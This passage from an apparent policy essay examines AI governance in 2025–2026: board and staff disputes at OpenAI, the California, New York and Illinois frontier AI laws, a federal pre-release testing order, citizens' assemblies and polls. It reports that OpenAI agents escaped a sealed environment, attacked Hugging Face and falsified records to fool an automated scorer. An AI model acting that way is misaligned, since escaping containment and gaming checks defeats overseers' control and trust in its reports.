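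These acts count in the developers' favour, but they do not show what companies would do if nobody were threatening to regulate them. OpenAI stopped its rollout two months after its agents attacked another company and around the time the president was preparing to meet the industry about safety. State laws on frontier AI were already in force or about to take effect. Anthropic and OpenAI are also the two companies that have promised the most, so their behaviour is weak evidence about Meta or SpaceXAI.

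### The failed removal of Sam Altman

The fourth layer of the accord relies on directors who are willing and able to overrule management. OpenAI's directors tried to overrule theirs in 2023. The company was then unusual in that a non-profit board, with a duty to humanity rather than to investors, controlled the business. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave few details.

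OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they lacked the support to make the dismissal last. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

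The directors may have been wrong to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal and that the dispute had not arisen from concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. So the dispute was not simply between safety and profit, and people who know the facts still disagree about it.

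Whoever was right, the directors could not enforce a decision that the staff and the main investor opposed. A board committee set up under the accord could face the same problem if it tried to stop a valuable model. An order from a regulator would be harder to escape, because employees who left for Microsoft would face the same rules there.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The second layer of the accord relies on employees who will report bad news. On 9 October 2026, ten days after Brockman signed the accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and it denied that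 their dismissal had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job and that he had been told the problem was how he did it. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

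Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company with valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the disagreement was over what an employee may tell an outside evaluator, and OpenAI had just promised evaluators more access. Even if the company acted properly, other employees may become more careful about what they tell METR, because they cannot see the evidence either.

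A court could examine the evidence and hear both sides under oath, and California's law on frontier AI includes protections for whistleblowers. Under the accord alone, a member of an internal safety team in a dispute with management can appeal only to the company's board.

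## Whether governments and citizens can decide well and in time

California's frontier AI law lets safety employees take complaints outside the company, but it protects only certain disclosures to certain people, so it might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Legal details like these determine how much public institutions can do about the dangers that worry them.

### How a scenario became a legal duty

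Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill (SB) 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The legislators did not wait for a disaster. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, they acted on a "concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A court cannot enforce a concern, so they defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come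 from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers the ways harm happens in the familiar scenarios, but it does not require a model to be superintelligent or hate anyone. The law sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability, so a company cannot avoid its duties by arguing that a foreseeable disaster has only a 1% chance of happening. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which will disappoint people who fear the government more than the companies.

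The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report on their risk assessments. About every three months, they also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

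The attorney general can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about it. This makes voluntary promises more valuable. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so Anthropic could no longer drop a promise as quietly as it dropped the one about its level 4 safeguards.

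But the company writes the framework, so a careless developer can comply by promising little. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the final law doesn't require any.

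### Whether the law would have caught the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test of the reporting duty, because legislators had imagined something like it. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and two others require death or bodily injury. The attack injured nobody and did minimal economic damage, so it could probably count only as the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test meant to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

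OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed environment, and some falsified records, but they did so mostly to fool an automated scorer. A lawyer could argue either way about whether California's law covered the incident, so OpenAI might not have been required to report one of the most serious known cases of AI agents escaping control. According to a second committee analysis from the California State Assembly, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", which helps explain the gap. The legislators anticipated a failure but mostly required companies to report it only after somebody had been hurt.

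The protection for whistleblowers is strong but narrow. If retaliation appears to have contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But the protection covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and they need reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger to the public. They also must report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act. METR, a private evaluator, is none of these, so the protection probably would not cover what Tomek Korbak told METR, although other employment laws might.

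### New York and Illinois

New York's legislators initially went much further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Companies would also have had to report a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if the event was evidence of increased danger. This reporting rule describes the July attack much better than California's wording does.

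Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her complaint had some merit because the bill did not define an unreasonable risk, though courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care in negligence cases. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It does not ban dangerous releases, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original maximums.

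Illinois then added the audits that California had dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, a large developer has to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it meets the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The three laws compare as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
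|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | 29 September 2025 | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| **In effect** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Outside audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **Whistleblower section** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

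The Illinois audits are more open than those under the September White House accord. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the fee may not depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as Enron did.

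The fines are tiny for companies of this size. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, $1 million pays for less than 15 minutes of computing. Companies that obey will do so mainly to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

Even so, the laws may affect developers far beyond the three states. Lawmakers estimate that the states together account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois), and a developer is unlikely to follow one safety framework in those states and another elsewhere. But Congress could override the laws. In June, members of both parties released a draft that would temporarily block certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

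### Whether fear has produced bans

None of these three laws lets an official block a model because it is dangerous, although critics of cautionary tales warn that frightened legislators will ban technologies. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement mostly contains names, addresses and owners. The laws' requirements are the sort of inexpensive precautions that the Rio Declaration recommends when the evidence is incomplete.

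The critics can point to New York's original bill, because legislators passed a conditional ban and the governor had to negotiate its removal. They can also argue that disclosure is only the first step, as Amodei does in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Anthropic supported all three state laws partly because they would produce evidence for designing stricter ones, and he now thinks it is time for stricter rules. But adding restrictions as evidence accumulates is close to what Thierer asks for when he demands proof of actual harm.

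Meanwhile, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the European Union AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Most of these duties had been due in August 2026. The delay is evidence against the fear that governments cannot relax a precaution once it is law, though it does not show whether the duties are wise. It also leaves people without those protections for longer.

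Federal officials came closest to imposing a ban, and they needed no new law to do it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government subjected two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security. The restriction was temporary, and it came after an earlier Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, so officials could judge what such models could do from real evidence rather than from films.

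### A voluntary test with secret rules

That same month, the federal government set up a process for testing models before release. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other "trusted partners", so the public release may be later still. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

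Officials had considered stronger versions. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a voluntary draft in May allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted to cut that to 14. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trump withdrew this draft after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, urged him to reconsider.

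The order's test measures hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon might not qualify. Senator Josh Hawley welcomed the order but wants compulsory evaluations run by the Department of Energy. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

The government finished the detailed testing framework by early August but has not published it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train its model to pass and a hacker could learn from them. It is much harder to see why officials should hide who reads the results or what happens when a model does badly. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*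 reported that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results, or even say whether a company had taken part.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute said the government's role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies that have quarrelled with the administration. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after such a quarrel. If an official delayed one company's model for 30 days and approved a rival's after three, outsiders could not tell whether the first model was more dangerous or its maker was out of favour.

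Congress has corrected this sort of arrangement before, when it took responsibility for civilian computer security away from the NSA, but only after more than three years.

### Whether public institutions are too slow

Amodei thinks that Congress needs several years to act, and that even the more helpful recent moves by policymakers are at least a year behind the technology. The record is more varied than that:

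- SB 53 became law less than nine months after its introduction and took effect three months later.
- New York's RAISE Act will take effect 21 months after its introduction.
- The EU's postponement took about eight months from proposal to law.
- Federal officials had a testing framework about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

The executive branch acted fastest, but its framework is voluntary and secret, while the slower state laws are binding and public. The year counted for California leaves out the time spent on SB 1047. Counting from that bill's introduction in early 2024, the state took nearly two years to bring a frontier AI law into effect.

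These delays are long compared with the time the warnings allow. Amodei's botnet warning in September covered only the next six to twelve months. If a legislature had started work on a law that day and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the law would have taken effect at the end of that period. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. The speed objection is therefore strong against passing a new statute for each new danger.

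The argument that governments cannot decide in time is weaker when an agency already has authority before the danger appears. New York's AI law takes a small step toward giving an agency that authority by letting the Department of Financial Services write further reporting rules without a new statute. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the definitions in the state's AI law. Neither law lets these agencies block a model.

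Amodei would go much further. He wants independent testers to examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only if it failed on one of these dangers, and the law would need safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for an agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Private organisations could probably hire specialists more easily, but they would need protection from the developers' influence.

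He worries that detailed early rules would miss the real dangers, partly because of Anthropic's own safety policies. He thinks minor items on a fixed list could easily take up 95% of the effort. A company can revise its list much more easily than a legislature can. This is a reason to give an agency a clear purpose and let it update the tests, rather than leave the tests to the companies.

Acting quickly is not enough, as the rushed swine flu vaccinations of 1976 showed. An agency that can block an AI model in a day also needs to explain its decision and let a court review it.

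### Whether the rules protect the largest companies

Regulatory capture can take several forms, which call for different remedies. The best-known charge is that large companies welcome expensive rules because small rivals cannot afford to comply. Critics are suspicious of Anthropic because it helped pass all three state laws.

The laws provide little support for this charge. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million does not have to publish a safety framework. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents, which costs little if there are none. Suppose the full set of duties costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached the threshold and 0.01% for one with $50 billion, so the burden is heavier for the smaller company. But that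 company would still spend far more on training a competitive model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cost of computing is a much greater barrier to competition than the cost of compliance.

Large companies may also use their influence to keep rules weak. The federal review was mandatory in an early draft, then became voluntary and lasted 90 days, and was later cut to 30. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. These changes suited large developers, though that alone doesn't prove the companies caused them. The state laws also require developers to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", and the biggest companies have the most say in what those are. Fewer rules, the usual libertarian remedy, would give the companies what they wanted, so someone worried about this kind of capture should want stronger or more independent rules.

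The unpublished federal framework is a better example of rules that favour established firms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that have read the framework are the big ones, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Some smaller companies did attend a meeting about it in August, according to Forlini, but a newcomer cannot design a model to meet a standard it is not allowed to read. The government could easily fix this by publishing everything except the test itself.

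### Citizens' assemblies

So far, citizens can see little of what companies tell officials. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The states will instead publish yearly summaries that don't name the companies, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies are involved, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

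A citizens' assembly can give ordinary people a larger part, much as Dahl hoped his minipopulus would. In 2023, the non-profit Center for New Democratic Processes and researchers at Syracuse University held the US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence. They recruited 40 adults from across the country to broadly reflect its population. The members met online, learned about high-risk uses of AI from specialists, discussed them and wrote recommendations.

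The 40 members sensibly wanted agencies and courts, not developers, to assign responsibility for harm, but they are a small sample. If 24 of them (60%) supported a proposal, the share of all Americans who would agree after the same discussions could easily be from 45% to 75%. No public body had promised to act on the members' recommendations, and no federal law appears to have resulted from them. State attorneys general and courts now enforce some AI safety duties, which is partly what the members wanted, but nothing suggests that legislators got the idea from them.

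Taiwan held a larger assembly, with a clearer outcome, in March 2024. Scammers were using AI to make fake advertisements in which famous people seemed to recommend investments. The government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 people from those who volunteered. They discussed the problem online in small groups, and large majorities supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements. In July, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to verify this and can make them share liability for victims' losses.

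The assembly deserves only part of the credit, because Taiwan had already passed narrower rules on investment advertisements in 2023 and officials were looking for ways to extend them. Only about one in 450 of the people who received a message took part, so the members may have been unusually interested in the subject even if their ages and home towns matched the population's. But the discussion gave legislators evidence that people would accept a duty to identify advertisers, which critics could otherwise have attacked as a threat to free speech.

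The Taiwanese government and the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which asked residents to review DNA research in 1976, both consulted citizens about decisions they had to make. The American assembly had no particular body to advise. Three cases cannot prove a rule, but an assembly seems much more likely to matter if a public body has asked it a question and must respond to its advice. Fraudulent advertisements, the subject in Taiwan, are also easier to judge than frontier models. Members of an assembly on frontier AI would need access to evidence that companies and governments now keep secret.

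### What polls can authorise

Polls reach far more people than assemblies do, but usually don't give them time to learn about the subject. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

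These results show that more than a few researchers are worried. They also show that voters would probably not punish legislators for considering safety rules. But people can be concerned about a threat without thinking it likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, and so could someone who puts it at 50%.

The answer "too fast" also doesn't specify a policy. One person might want a six-week delay in training, another a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a third might only want AI companies to stop replacing workers. The question did not mention lost medical advances or China's progress, and some people would change their answers if it did. A legislature can treat the 64% as a reason to work on the problem, but its authority for a particular law has to come from elections and a public vote on the actual text.

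People who want slower development may also distrust the government that would impose it. CBS News polling found that nearly two-thirds of Americans think government policy probably won't ensure that AI is used appropriately. If this figure and the AP-NORC one are both accurate, at least 29% of Americans hold both views. Some of them may think the government will do too little, and others that it will abuse its power, so a promise of more regulation would not reassure them all.
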